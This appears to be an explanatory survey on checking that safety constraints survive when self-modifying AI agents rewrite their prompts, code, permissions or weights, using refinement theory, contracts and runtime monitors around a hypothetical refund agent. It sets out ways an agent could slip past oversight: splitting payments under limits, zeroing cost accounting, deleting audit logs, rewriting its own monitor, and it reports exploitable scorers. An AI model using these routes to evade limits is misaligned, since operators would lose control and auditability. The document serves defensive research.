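# Checking that safety constraints survive an agent's modifications of itself

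## Self-modifying agents and what it means for a constraint to survive

Here, an agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can issue payments, send emails or edit files as well as answer questions. A self-modifying agent can also make lasting changes to its own instructions, memory, settings, program code or underlying neural network. Developers allow this because an agent that keeps what it learned on earlier tasks can do better on later ones. They also place constraints on agents, such as spending limits and privacy rules, and check that the current version follows them. If the agent then modifies itself, those checks apply to a version that is no longer running.

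Software engineers face a related problem when they replace a program that other systems depend on. The formal relation they use for a safe replacement is refinement, which means that the new program does only what the old program, or a written specification, allows. For agents, researchers hope to express "the new version still satisfies every constraint of the old one" as a relation of this kind and check it before each change takes effect. Alternatively, an operator can let the agent change freely and block forbidden actions from outside, or test each new version on a large sample of cases and accept some risk of error. How well any of these approaches works depends on which part of the agent changes and on what "still satisfies" means.

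### What an agent is made of and what it rewrites

In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examine the source code of eleven coding agents and define an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is a neural network whose weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it responds to text. The harness is everything around the model: the prompts that contain its standing instructions, the memory kept between sessions, the configuration files, the tools the model can call, and the control code that passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in its output. One of the eleven agents has a harness of only about 100 lines of Python.

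*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts permissions, approvals and logs as parts of the harness, so an agent with write access to its whole harness can rewrite the limits on its own actions. The paper counts a change as a modification only if the system builds it from feedback on its own runs and later runs load it. Context compaction, in which an agent replaces its long working context with a shorter summary so that it can continue, does not modify the harness if it follows fixed rules, but changing the rules for what to remember can be a modification.

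Many deployed agents rewrite text and small reusable procedures but not their core code. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* creates "skills" from experience and improves them during use. *Autoreflection* (2026) reports that agents built on the OpenClaw framework can edit their own SOUL.md, a file about the agent's character that the agent rereads at regular intervals. Even small text edits can affect unrelated tasks. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, Treude and Baltes (2026) asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to review 30 finished tasks and propose changes to its harness, and it proposed 125. One of the changes they tried was a file listing software tests already known to fail, with an instruction to attribute any other failure to the agent's own edits. The file was meant to save the agent from re-running tests on the unmodified code. On an unrelated task, the agent re-ran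 tests on the unmodified code in four of five sessions with the file and in none of the five sessions without it.

Other systems edit the program itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent and let it rewrite its own Python code over 80 rounds, while the language model inside it stayed fixed. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, rose from 20% to 50%. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite helps. Zhang and colleagues regard such proofs as impossible in practice and rely on benchmark scores instead. These scores measure how well a version writes code and would not by themselves reveal a lost constraint.

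In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep seven kinds of harness component in separate files, including the system prompt, the tools and the long-term memory. An editing agent revises these files after each round of tests. The harness it edits belongs to another agent, though the same model powers both. Ten rounds raised the success rate on 89 command-line tasks from 69.7% to 77.0%. For every edit, the editing agent also had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. It predicted the fixes reliably but failed to foresee the breakages, which suggests that an agent's own assessment of its changes is not enough.

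*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) documents an agent's self-modification over months of use. The agent can change its prompts, tools and core code, but a panel of language models reviews each change first. One deployment, named Hope, ran for 161 days up to August 2026 and made 1,085 such changes. In recent months, the reviewers blocked 63.5% of its attempts.

Changes to the weights remain rarer. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Liu (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its graded answers. The model edited the weights without a training run and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Smaller models in one family either made no edit or broke themselves.

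The systems that rewrite code all prevent the agent from changing some part of the system. Zhang and colleagues did not let their agents alter the procedure that selects which versions to develop further. Lin and colleagues made the test verifier and the model settings read-only. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness, with a fixed core that rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a protected file. The core still had flaws, since two of the scoring programs the operator had written stayed exploitable for a full iteration.

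### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. A customer writes in, and the agent looks up the order, decides what the shop owes, sends the payment and replies. The shop has set five constraints:

1. The agent makes no refund over $500 without human approval.
2. Its outgoing messages reveal nothing about other customers.
3. It always obeys a stop request.
4. Fewer than 1 refund in 10,000 goes to the wrong person.
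5. It treats customers fairly.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, which documents a language for writing permissions for agents' tools, gives a practical example similar to the approval constraint. The English requirement for a refund tool limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule meant to enforce it permits only refunds below $500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500 that the requirement allows. This error is on the cautious side, but it shows how easily a constraint changes when someone restates it.

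After some weeks the agent proposes three changes to itself. The first cuts its prompt to half the length to save money on every call, and merges a specific instruction never to mention another customer's order into a general one to respect privacy. The second combines two rules in its permissions file into one shorter rule. One of them, like a rule in another AWS guide, lets a user named "refund-agent" make refunds under $500, and the other allows larger refunds once a human approval is on record. The third patches the refund routine, the code that decides whether a refund must wait for approval and then sends the payment. The old routine forces the agent to ask a person about any refund over $200, a threshold its programmer chose out of caution. The patch raises it to $400 because staff had approved nearly every request between those amounts.

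### Traces, safety and liveness

To determine whether such a change respects a constraint, we need a description of behaviour that does not depend on the agent's internal workings. A trace is the sequence of outwardly visible events in one run. In one possible trace, the refund agent receives a request for $350, looks up the order, asks for approval, receives it, pays $350 and sends a message. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records traces of tool-using agents in much this way, with the name, arguments and result of each tool call.

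In the simplest case a constraint is then a set of permitted traces. The idea goes back to work on concurrent programs, where Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, defined a property as a set of executions and said that it holds for a program if the set contains every execution of that program. Write T(A) for the set of all traces that agent A can produce and P for the traces a constraint permits. The agent satisfies the constraint when

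T(A) ⊆ P.

T(A) covers everything the agent could do, including what it never did in testing. A language model generates text partly at random and gives some small probability to almost any text. The trace set of a model alone is therefore so large that it satisfies hardly any constraint. The set becomes informative where ordinary code narrows it, for example when the refund routine does not send a payment until an approval arrives. T(A) does not record how often each trace occurs.

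Alpern and Schneider separate two kinds of property. A safety property stipulates that some bad thing never happens. Formally, if a trace σ violates P, then some finite beginning of it, σᵢ, has already gone wrong beyond repair:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P.

The approval constraint is a safety property. If the agent pays $600 without approval, it violates the constraint at that moment, and nothing it does afterwards can undo the violation. A monitor that checks each action before it happens can in principle block the payment.

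A liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Here every finite beginning α still has a chance:

for every α there is a continuation β such that αβ ∈ P.

"The agent eventually obeys every stop request" is a constraint of this kind. An agent that has ignored a request for an hour might still stop in the next second, so no finite record can show that the constraint was violated. Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave "eventually" constraints out of their live checks and evaluate them once the run has ended. An operator who wants to stop a misbehaving agent needs a stronger guarantee. Adding a deadline, say five seconds, turns the constraint into a safety property if the trace records the time, because a violation is then visible at the deadline. Ouroboros has a strict emergency-stop rule, which requires the operator's command to halt every process immediately.

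Safety properties alone are too easy to satisfy. A system that does nothing satisfies all of them, as the newsletter Computer Things notes, and a refund agent that never paid anyone would never violate the approval constraint. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so any constraint that is a set of traces can be expressed as a combination of the two.

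The shop's remaining constraints are harder to express in that form. Whether a message reveals something about another customer can depend on what the agent would have written if that customer's records had been different, so checking it means comparing several traces. The error rate is a proportion over many refunds, so one misdirected payment does not breach the constraint. Someone has to decide what fairness requires before it can be checked.

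### Three readings of "survives"

Papers on self-modifying agents often describe safety as surviving or persisting. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) frames the problem as whether every new capability preserves the safety of the last. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask whether safety properties survive as an agent accumulates and reuses experience. These phrases could describe at least three different relations between the old version and the new.

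- Same behaviour: the new version can do exactly what the old one could, T(new) = T(old).
- No new behaviour: the new version does only what the old one could do, T(new) ⊆ T(old). This is the core of refinement, whose formal rules add further conditions.
- Constraints met: the new version satisfies each stated constraint, T(new) ⊆ P for every P on the list.

With the threshold at $400, the patched refund routine lets the agent pay out $350 without asking anyone, which the old version could never do. The patch therefore fails the first two tests, but it meets the approval constraint because every refund over $500 still waits for a person's approval.

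Now suppose the patch had lowered the threshold to $100. The agent can no longer pay a $150 refund on its own, so its behaviour has changed, but the patch adds no new behaviour if the old version could already ask about small refunds. If the old version never asked about a $150 refund, asking is a new trace. The patched agent then fails the test of no new behaviour even though it is more cautious, because the test checks whether its traces are contained in the old version's, not how cautious it is.

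Both comparisons with the old version also assume that it behaved correctly. If the old routine had a defect that made it skip the approval step whenever the order database was down, a patch that only tidied the code would preserve that defect.

| Change to the refund routine | Same behaviour | No new behaviour | Approval constraint met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold raised from $200 to $400 | no | no | yes |
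| Threshold lowered from $200 to $100 | no | yes | yes |
| Code tidied, old defect kept | yes | yes | no |

If the old version satisfies a constraint P, then T(new) ⊆ T(old) ⊆ P, so the new version satisfies it too. This holds for every constraint the old version satisfies, including those nobody wrote down. For example, the shop's accountants may have come to rely on finding a named approver for every refund over $200. That expectation is not listed, so a check of the listed constraints would let the $400 patch through, whereas a check for new behaviour would stop it. But checking for new behaviour would also stop nearly every worthwhile improvement, since a new tool or skill is meant to let the agent do something it could not do before.

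Some proposals are stricter still and consider the agent's identity as well as its behaviour. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, argue that a user's permission may lapse after certain kinds of change, even if everything the new version can do stays within the old limits, because the user evaluated a different agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) suggests tying an agent's credentials to a cryptographic fingerprint of its prompt, model, tools and memory, so that any change to these cancels the credentials. The fingerprint is easy to check, but it can change when the agent's behaviour doesn't, so the refund agent would need new authorization even after deleting a comma from its prompt.

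With a written specification, the operator can permit some new behaviour without relying only on a short list of constraints. The operator defines a set S of everything the agent may do and requires T(new) ⊆ S. This is the test of no new behaviour if S is the old version's trace set, and the test of constraints met if S is everything the listed constraints jointly permit. The shop could choose an S between these two, such as one that allows any approval threshold up to $500 but requires a named approver for every refund over $200 that the accountants have to audit.

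## The case for proving that each new version refines the constraints

Tests show only what an agent did in the cases someone tried, while a proof about T(new) also covers the rest, including those where a customer is trying hard to trick the agent. The operator can demand the proof before a change takes effect, so no customer deals with an unchecked version. Proof is most attractive for an agent that changes itself often, because an oversight that is rare in any one change becomes likely over a thousand.

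### What trace inclusion guarantees

Refinement as trace inclusion, T(new) ⊆ T(old), concerns only behavior visible from outside. Jim Saxe's review, printed with Abadi and Lamport's *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (1988), illustrates this with a client who orders a box containing a certain circuit and receives a block of epoxy containing a different one. If the block's behavior at its wires is always something the ordered circuit could have done, the client cannot detect the substitution without breaking the block open. For an agent, the wires correspond to tool calls, messages and payments. The new version may reason differently or store its memory in another format, as long as it produces no sequence of these actions that the old version could not have produced.

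Every safety property of the old version then carries over to the new one. Write Bad(P) for the bad beginnings of a safety property P, the finite sequences of events that already violate it beyond repair, and F(A) for all the finite beginnings of agent A's traces. The agent satisfies P exactly when

F(A) ∩ Bad(P) = ∅.

Suppose now that F(new) ⊆ F(old). If the old agent satisfies P, then F(old) contains no bad beginning. Its subset F(new) therefore contains none either, so the new agent also satisfies P.

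Baier and Katoen (2008), in *Principles of Model Checking*, also prove the converse for systems whose runs never get stuck. Suppose the new agent keeps every safety property of the old one. One of those properties is "everything so far is something the old agent could have done". The old agent satisfies it trivially, and it is a safety property because any violation shows up at the first event that departs from the old agent's behaviour. The new agent must therefore satisfy it too, so F(new) ⊆ F(old). An operator who wants to keep every safety property of the old version, including the unwritten ones, therefore has to forbid all new behaviour.

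Checking that every finite trace prefix of the new version also occurs in the old one guarantees only that safety properties are preserved. If every complete, infinite trace of the new version is also a trace of the old one, the new version keeps every property of the old one that can be defined as a set of traces, including liveness properties (Katoen 2019, *Safety and Liveness Properties*).

An agent has far too many traces for anyone to compare them one by one. Abadi and Lamport instead use a refinement mapping, a function f that translates each internal state of the new system into a state of the old one with the same visible part. Suppose the old refund routine keeps a separate list of approvals for each order, and a patch moves all approvals into one table. Here f sorts the table's rows back into lists. The proof must show that the new routine's starting state translates into a permitted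 starting state of the old one, and that each step of the new routine translates into a step of the old one or into no change at all. By induction, every run of the new routine, even an endless one, then corresponds to a run of the old one that looks the same from outside, so the proof only has to examine the starting state and single steps.

Sometimes no such function exists even though the refinement holds. One system might choose ten values in advance and then display them, while another chooses each value as it displays it. The two look identical from outside, but the second has no state that could be translated into the first's ten stored values. Abadi and Lamport handle such cases by adding bookkeeping variables that record past events or anticipate future choices. They prove that this always works for safety properties if the specifications are suitably written. So in principle the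 method does not miss valid refinements, although someone still has to find the mapping.

The two versions must also describe visible events in the same way. Abadi and Lamport point out that if one specification gives a register's starting value as −3 and another gives it as the bits 1111100, nobody can compare them without knowing how to read the bits as a number. Omissions are more dangerous for an agent, because if it gains a tool whose calls the trace does not record, the inclusion can hold while the agent does something new.

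### Replacing one part of the agent

Trace inclusion compares whole agents, but most modifications replace a single part that other parts rely on, such as the refund routine. The standard account of when such a replacement is safe comes from object-oriented programming, where programs are built from objects that offer a fixed set of operations. Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, require that anything provable about objects of the original type should also be true of objects of the replacement type. They limit this to safety properties and turn it into rules that a programmer can check:

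- Inputs: the new operation accepts at least the inputs the old one accepted. If pre is the condition on inputs, then pre(old) ⇒ pre(new).
- Results: the new operation promises at least what the old one promised. If post is the condition on results, then post(new) ⇒ post(old).
- History: whatever the old type guarantees about how an object changes over time, the new type guarantees too.

The new operation also must not raise errors that the old one never raised, since callers will not be ready for them. Under these rules, a new refund routine can start accepting orders from last year, and it can guarantee payment within a day where the old one guaranteed it within a week. However, it must not start rejecting gift card orders that the old one accepted.

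The history rule catches replacements that pass all the other rules. Liskov and Wing describe a window on a screen that accepts only moves to the north-east. A replacement accepts moves in any direction, so it accepts more inputs, and it still shifts the window by exactly the requested amount. Yet a program that relied on windows never moving south-west will now fail. Adding an operation can cause the same problem even if the existing ones don't change. In another example, a set lets users insert elements but not delete them, so they can count on every element staying. The shop's approval log might be such a set. If the agent gives itself a tool that deletes old log entries, the refund routine works as before, but the accountants can no longer audit last month's refunds.

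Payments in instalments show why this matters for spending limits. Suppose the shop has accepted the patch that lets the agent pay up to $400 without asking. A later patch splits large refunds into equal parts, so an $800 refund becomes two payments of $400. Each call to the payment tool has a valid order number, stays within the limit and pays exactly the amount requested, so every check on a single call passes. The shop pays out $800 without any person seeing the request.

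A history constraint on the total would stop this. Let u(o) be the money the agent has paid on order o without approval. For any earlier state ρ and later state ψ, the shop could require

u_ψ(o) − u_ρ(o) ≤ 500.

Between the start of the run and the second payment, u rises from 0 to 800, so the patch fails.

The part of the agent that upholds this constraint also matters. Liskov and Wing offer an alternative to listing history constraints, which is to allow a new operation if the programmer can explain its effect as a sequence of old operations. Replacing the top item of a stack, for example, has the same effect as removing one item and adding another. A "split refund" operation would pass this test for the payment tool, since anyone could always have called the tool twice. The total stayed low only because the old agent's control code never made the second call. A proof about the payment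 tool alone would therefore not reveal the problem, but comparing the whole agent's traces would.

### Refinement between contracts

David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026), in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, define refinement for written limits on an agent's actions. Their agents break into websites with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. In their main example, the agent may test one company's domain with two harmless kinds of web request, may send at most 10,000 of them, and may report only to the operator's dashboard. They write such a contract as

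C = ⟨S, E_allow, E_forbid, B, D, Res, cost, flows⟩.

The scope S is the set of targets the agent may act on. E_allow and E_forbid describe allowed and forbidden effects, and a ban overrides a permission. Res lists the resources to track, B sets a budget for each, and the function cost gives the amount of each that an event uses. D specifies which kinds of data may go to which recipients, and the function flows extracts the data transfers an event declares. An event is admissible if its target is in scope, its effect is allowed and not forbidden, the running resource totals including this event stay within budget, and D permits every declared transfer. A trace satisfies the contract if each of its events is admissible given the events before it.

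A contract C for the refund agent can take the same form. The table compares it with a stricter contract C′ that the agent might propose for its next version, and gives the condition each part must meet for C′ to refine C.

| Part | The shop's contract C | Condition for refinement | The proposed contract C′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | all of the shop's orders | S′ ⊆ S | orders from the past year |
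| Allowed effects | look-ups, messages, refunds up to $500, larger refunds marked as approved | E′_allow ⊆ E_allow | the same, but unapproved refunds only up to $400 |
| Forbidden effects | deleting an order record | E_forbid ⊆ E′_forbid | deleting or editing an order record |
| Budgets | $500 of unapproved refunds per order | B′(r) ≤ B(r) for every r | $400 per order |
| Disclosure | order details go to the customer who placed the order and to the accountants | D′ ⊆ D | order details go only to that customer |
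| Tracked resources | unapproved refunds on each order | Res ⊆ Res′ | unchanged |
| Accounting | each unapproved refund counts in full; each message declares whose data it contains | cost′ = cost and flows′ = flows | unchanged |

Most of the conditions require the new contract to permit no more than the old one. The condition on forbidden effects requires the new contract to forbid everything the old one did, and allows it to forbid more, because a longer list of bans is stricter.

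The rules on allowed effects apply only to a single event, so they cannot be used to search earlier events for the approval that the refund contract requires. Other code has to look up the approval first and attach a mark to the payment event. David and colleagues ask for the same step when disclosure depends on earlier events. The agent must not be able to write the mark itself, because it could then mark payments that nobody had approved.

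Their refinement theorem states that if C′ refines C, every trace that satisfies C′ also satisfies C:

C′ ⊑ C and τ ⊨ C′ ⇒ τ ⊨ C.

The proof checks each condition of C for an arbitrary event in a trace that satisfies C′. The event's target is in S′, so it is in S. Its effect is in E′_allow, so it is in E_allow. C′ does not ban the effect, so neither does C, because C′ bans everything that C bans. The event also stays within budget, because C′ tracks every resource r that C tracks and counts it in the same way, so the running total is at most B′(r), which is at most B(r). The event declares the same transfers under both contracts, and D permits everything that D′ permits. The event is therefore admissible under C. The same holds for every event in the trace, so the trace satisfies C.

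David and colleagues checked this proof in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The check covers all contracts of this form. Someone still has to show that a particular C′ meets the conditions, which can be harder than judging a single event because S′ ⊆ S is a claim about every possible target.

The accounting condition may be the easiest to overlook when an agent edits its own configuration. Suppose the agent leaves every limit unchanged but proposes a new cost function that counts payments of $400 or less as zero, to save on bookkeeping. The budget is still $500 per order, but two $400 payments now fit within it. Dropping a resource from the tracked list has a similar effect, because its budget stays in the file but nothing checks spending against it. If flows declared no data transfers, the disclosure rule would never block a message. A reviewer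 who compared only the limits would accept all three changes.

These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. If the agent rewrote its accounts in cents and set the budget to 50,000, the new contract would permit the same refunds but still fail, because the cost function and the budget figure would both have changed. An operator would need some further argument to let a harmless change like this through.

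The theorem also leaves a gap between contracts and agents. It covers traces that satisfy C′, and the new version might not keep to C′. The operator can close the gap by proving that the agent's code produces only traces that satisfy C′, or, as David and colleagues do, by running the agent behind a monitor that denies every other action. With either in place,

T(new) ⊆ {τ : τ ⊨ C′} ⊆ {τ : τ ⊨ C}.

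A contract of this form covers the approval constraint well but the privacy constraint only partly, since a mislabeled message would pass. It does not fit the shop's error-rate limits or its fairness requirement.

### The old version or the written constraints

The operator has to choose whether each new version must refine the old version or the written constraints. Refining the old version rules out new behaviour, but if a new version only has to refine the written constraints, it may violate constraints that nobody wrote down.

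Liskov and Wing faced nearly the same choice. If programmers have to explain every new operation in terms of old ones, the replacement keeps everything that users could prove about the original. If the designer instead lists the history properties that matter, replacements have to keep only those. They prefer the list because it permits more replacements and does not force later versions to preserve a property that held only because of a mistake in the original. They acknowledge that users cannot rely on a property the designer leaves out, but in their experience the right constraint is "usually obvious".

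That experience came from sets, stacks and counters, which each have a handful of operations. A refund agent deals with customers, accountants, banks and tax rules, and its designer is unlikely to know everything that others have come to expect of it. *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment* (Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, 2007) shows how this problem arises even in a tiny program. Its specification describes a collection that accepts numbers and gives them back in any order. A programmer implements it as a queue, so numbers come out in the order they went in. The specification doesn't settle whether later versions must keep that order. Similarly, the old refund agent might handle requests in order of arrival only because that was easiest to program. A new version that pays small refunds first would satisfy every constraint on the shop's list, but customers with large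 refunds would wait longer than before.

Banach and colleagues recommend deciding explicitly which description captures all the requirements and can serve as the contract between the customer and the programmer. More detailed versions may have additional properties, but nobody is entitled to rely on them. For a self-modifying agent, the operator would have to tell the accountants which of the agent's usual behaviors are guaranteed.

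For safety properties, refining the written constraints turns out to be the original question in other words. If S is the set of traces that the constraints P₁, …, Pₙ jointly permit, then

T(new) ⊆ S if and only if T(new) ⊆ Pᵢ for every i.

Checking that T(new) lies within the constraints does not involve the old version. Refinement offers useful methods for this check, such as mappings that reduce it to single steps and contracts that split it into parts, but it leaves just as much to prove. The difficulty is then in writing the constraints correctly and carrying out the check.

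Writing the constraints is harder than it looks. David and colleagues begin with a five-sentence brief for their security agent and find several gaps in it. The brief permits tests on all subdomains of a client's website, but it does not settle whether this includes a subdomain that another company hosts, or one that leads to the client's internal network. They note that a contract does not fix its author's mistakes, since the monitor enforces whatever the author wrote. The shop's rule of "no refund over $500" is also ambiguous. It allows the agent to split an $800 refund if "refund" means one payment, but not if it means everything paid back on one order. A proof would succeed under either reading. Requiring the new version to refine the old one would have prevented the split even if nobody noticed the ambiguity, provided that the old agent never paid twice on one order without approval.

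An operator can reduce the risk of omissions by letting each group write its own contract. The accountants could require a named approver for every refund they audit, and the privacy team could limit what messages contain. David and colleagues define a combination of two contracts that allows only what both allow, bans whatever either bans, and uses the lower budget. They prove that a trace satisfying the combination satisfies both contracts if the two track the same resources and use the same cost and flow functions. Without this condition the guarantee fails, because the combination uses only the first contract's accounting.

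Some improvements go beyond what any sensible contract written beforehand would allow. If the shop starts selling gift cards and wants the agent to refund them, it needs a broader contract, which will not be a refinement of the old one. David and colleagues leave such updates to future work, but they sketch a request that carries machine-checkable evidence, such as the operator's signature. The agent could then propose wider limits but not grant them to itself.

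### Long chains of changes

Refinement is transitive. If version 2 does only what version 1 could do, and version 1 only what version 0 could do, then

T(2) ⊆ T(1) ⊆ T(0),

and version 2 does only what version 0 could do. Contract refinement has the same property, because subset, "at most" and equality are all transitive. A chain of a thousand proved changes therefore links the last version to the first as tightly as a single proof would.

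When checks are reliable but not certain, the risk of missing a violation grows with each change. If each of the 1,085 changes that Hope, the Ouroboros deployment, made to itself had carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a constraint unnoticed, the chance of at least one such break would be about 66%. With proofs, that chance is zero, provided that the checker is sound and all versions record their visible events in the same way. A flaw in the checker or the recording could affect the proofs for every version at once.

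David and colleagues prove a related result about changes to an agent's structure, such as adding a subagent or swapping the model. If the starting arrangement is safe and every kind of change keeps a safe arrangement safe, then the arrangement is safe after any finite number of changes. To conclude that the agent still satisfies its contract, they must also assume that a safe arrangement produces only traces the contract permits. They describe the result as "assumption plumbing", and most of the work in a real deployment would be establishing those assumptions. In their worked example, "safe" means only that the monitor is on, and a change counts as safe if it leaves the monitor on.

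Transitivity also has a drawback when each version must refine the one before it, because a step can remove behaviour but never restore it. Suppose the shop's contract allows $500 of unapproved refunds per order. During a wave of fraud, the agent lowers its own budget to $400 and then to $250. When the fraud ends, it proposes returning to $400. The check rejects this because $400 is more than the previous version's $250, even though the contract allows it. After enough cautious changes, the agent might ask a person about every refund or stop paying refunds altogether, without violating any safety property.

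The operator can avoid this ratchet by comparing every version with the shop's contract rather than with the previous version. The agent's behaviour may then grow and shrink within fixed limits. Each version has its own proof, so the operator doesn't need a chain of proofs from one version to the next. Transitivity still helps to connect general rules to particular ones. If the refund routine refines the shop's contract, and that contract refines the limits a payment company sets for all its shops, then the routine also keeps within those limits.

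### Retrenchment

Software engineers found refinement too strict long before agents began rewriting themselves. Banach and colleagues report that practitioners thought it was obviously inadequate for real projects, while many researchers denied that there was a problem. In their example, the real version of the program that stores numbers has room for only ten. If it cannot accept an eleventh, it still refines the unlimited specification, because it only does less. If a programmer adds a more helpful response, such as reporting that the store is full, it no longer refines the specification, which contains no such step.

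One remedy is to rewrite the specification until the refinement holds. On a large project this may be impossible, because the specification also serves for certification or belongs to a customer who won't change it. Banach and colleagues propose a looser relation, which they call retrenchment. Let G(u, v) mean that state u of the old system corresponds to state v of the new one. Leaving inputs and outputs aside, refinement requires that

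if G(u, v) and the new system steps from v to v′, then the old system can step from u to some u′ with G(u′, v′).

Retrenchment changes this in two places:

if G(u, v) and W(u, v) and the new system steps from v to v′, then the old system can step from u to some u′ with G(u′, v′) or K(u′, v′).

The "within" relation W restricts the claim to the situations worth comparing. The "concedes" relation K describes how the two systems may differ if they no longer correspond after the step.

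Raising the refund agent's approval threshold from $200 to $400 fits this pattern, although the new version does not refine the old one. Here G means that both versions have the same payments and approvals on record. For a $150 refund, the two versions take the same step and G still holds. For a $350 refund, the old version pays after a person approves, and the new one pays at once. The payments still match, but only the old version records an approver. We would define K as exactly this difference, limited to refunds over $200 and up to $400.

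Banach, Poppleton and colleagues, in *Retrenchment and the Mondex Electronic Purse*, apply the method to a smartcard that held electronic cash. The card's developers had proved that its payment protocol refined a simple model in which money moves between two cards in a single step, and this proof was central to the card's high-level security certification. But the proof assumed an unlimited log of failed transfers, whereas the real log had room for about five. It also assumed that every possible log had a unique code, which the bank would send to tell the card that it could erase the log. Real cards computed the code with a hash function, which can give two different logs the same code, so in rare cases a card could accept the wrong code and erase records that nobody had saved.

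For the hash function, the concession would record that the system might lose a central security property, the ability to account for all the money even after failed transfers. Engineers would then have to estimate how likely such an error is. For the log, they would have to ensure that a cardholder with a full log gets a clear prompt to visit the bank. The original refinement proof could not represent either problem because its models left out the limits that caused them.

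Retrenchment gives up the guarantee that made refinement attractive, as Banach and colleagues acknowledge, and a broad enough K would allow almost any change. If the agent wrote its own concessions, it could write one that permits unapproved payments of any size. The operator would therefore have to check each concession against the written constraints. The one for the $400 threshold passes, since every refund over $500 still needs approval. The accountants would also learn from it, before the patch takes effect, that refunds between $200 and $400 will no longer have a named approver.

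## The case for enforcing constraints outside the part the agent can change

An operator who runs the agent behind a monitor may not need a proof about each new version. The monitor sees every action before it happens and blocks the ones the constraints forbid. If it never misses one, the actions that do take place satisfy the constraints, whatever the agent has become in the meantime. A modification may have garbled its prompt, or an attacker may have planted instructions in its memory, and the guarantee still holds. Write M(A) for agent A running behind monitor M. The operator has to show once that

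T(M(A)) ⊆ P for every agent A,

and "every agent" includes all later versions of this one.

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, compare this kind of protection to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control fails. They used the verification language Dafny to prove that PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, follows a written policy whatever actions the AI returns. The proof models the AI as a procedure with no body, which may return any action that the surrounding software accepts. It shows that the framework refines an abstract machine that obeys the policy. Because the proof is about the framework, it still holds if the model is replaced or retrained. But an agent that can rewrite its whole harness could rewrite PocketFlow too, so its monitor has to run in software it can't change.

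### Why the agent's behaviour does not enter the proof

The monitor that David and colleagues define applies their contract to one event at a time. It keeps a list τ of the events it has allowed so far. When the agent proposes an event e, the rule is

M(e, τ) = allow, if e is admissible after τ under the contract C; deny, otherwise.

The monitor adds each allowed event to the list and leaves the list unchanged when it denies one. For example, the shop limits unapproved refunds to $500 per order. If the agent refunds $300 on an order and then proposes another $300, the monitor denies the second refund because the total would be $600. The running total stays at $300, so if the agent then proposes $150, the monitor allows it.

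Let Q be any finite sequence of proposed events, and Run(Q) the events that the monitor lets through. The enforcement soundness theorem is

Run(Q) ⊨ C for every Q.

The proof is an induction over the events in Q. Before the agent proposes anything, the list is empty and satisfies the contract C, since it contains no event that could break it. Suppose the list τ satisfies C and the agent proposes e. If the monitor denies e, the list is still τ. If the monitor allows e, e is admissible after τ. Every earlier event was also admissible when it occurred, so the longer list satisfies C.

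The agent appears in this argument only through Q, and the proof does not depend on how Q came about. A careful version of the agent, a careless one and one that an attacker controls all produce some sequence of proposals, and the theorem covers every sequence. David and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. The proof is short because it assumes the difficult part, which is that every real effect reaches the monitor as a correctly described event before it happens.

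Checking each action when the agent attempts it also avoids a problem that no advance check can fully solve. Suppose the agent writes itself a new tool, and the shop wants to know whether the tool will ever try to delete an order record. The tool might simulate another program and delete a record if that program finishes. Predicting the deletion would then require predicting whether an arbitrary program finishes, which no algorithm can do in every case. An advance check can still block every harmful tool if it also rejects some harmless ones. The monitor can let the tool run and deny the deletion if the tool attempts it, which takes only a few comparisons per event.

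A monitor that can only allow or deny actions can enforce only safety properties. Schneider, who had earlier defined those properties with Alpern, established this limit, and *L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for self-extending agents, does not claim to exceed it. The limit is less serious for the shop's stop constraint, because the monitor can deny every action after a stop request and so keep the agent from doing more damage. However, it cannot make the agent finish a half-processed refund or tell the customer what happened.

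### A fixed ceiling for a changing agent

As an agent acquires skills and takes on new tasks, it needs different permissions. If the operator grants everything that later versions might need, early versions hold more power than they can use. If the operator grants only what the first version needs, the monitor blocks useful improvements. Zhang and Zhang address this by dividing a user's grant into three parts:

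- The ceiling is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the grant. Only a new grant from the user can raise it.
- The active authority is the part of the ceiling in force at the moment. It can shrink at any time, but grows only when the agent meets conditions set in advance.
- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant survives. Any other change suspends the grant.

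Whatever authority the running system proposes, the monitor keeps only what lies under the ceiling:

active = proposed ∩ ceiling.

The shop might set a ceiling of $500 for unapproved refunds and start the agent at $200. After a thousand refunds without a complaint, the active limit could rise to $400. If the agent proposed $800, the intersection with the ceiling would set its limit at $500. If the agent lowered its limit during a wave of fraud, it could later earn the old limit back. A rule that each version must refine the previous one would forbid that increase.

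An agent can produce some of this evidence itself, for instance by choosing a thousand easy refunds. Zhang and Zhang therefore treat a good record as a reason to expect fewer mistakes, but the security guarantee is still the ceiling. A tighter guarantee needs evidence the agent cannot produce itself, such as an accountant's signature for anything over $200. Zhang and Zhang criticise schemes that remove the last limit once an agent has performed well, because an agent that can reach every stage through its own conduct effectively has no limit.

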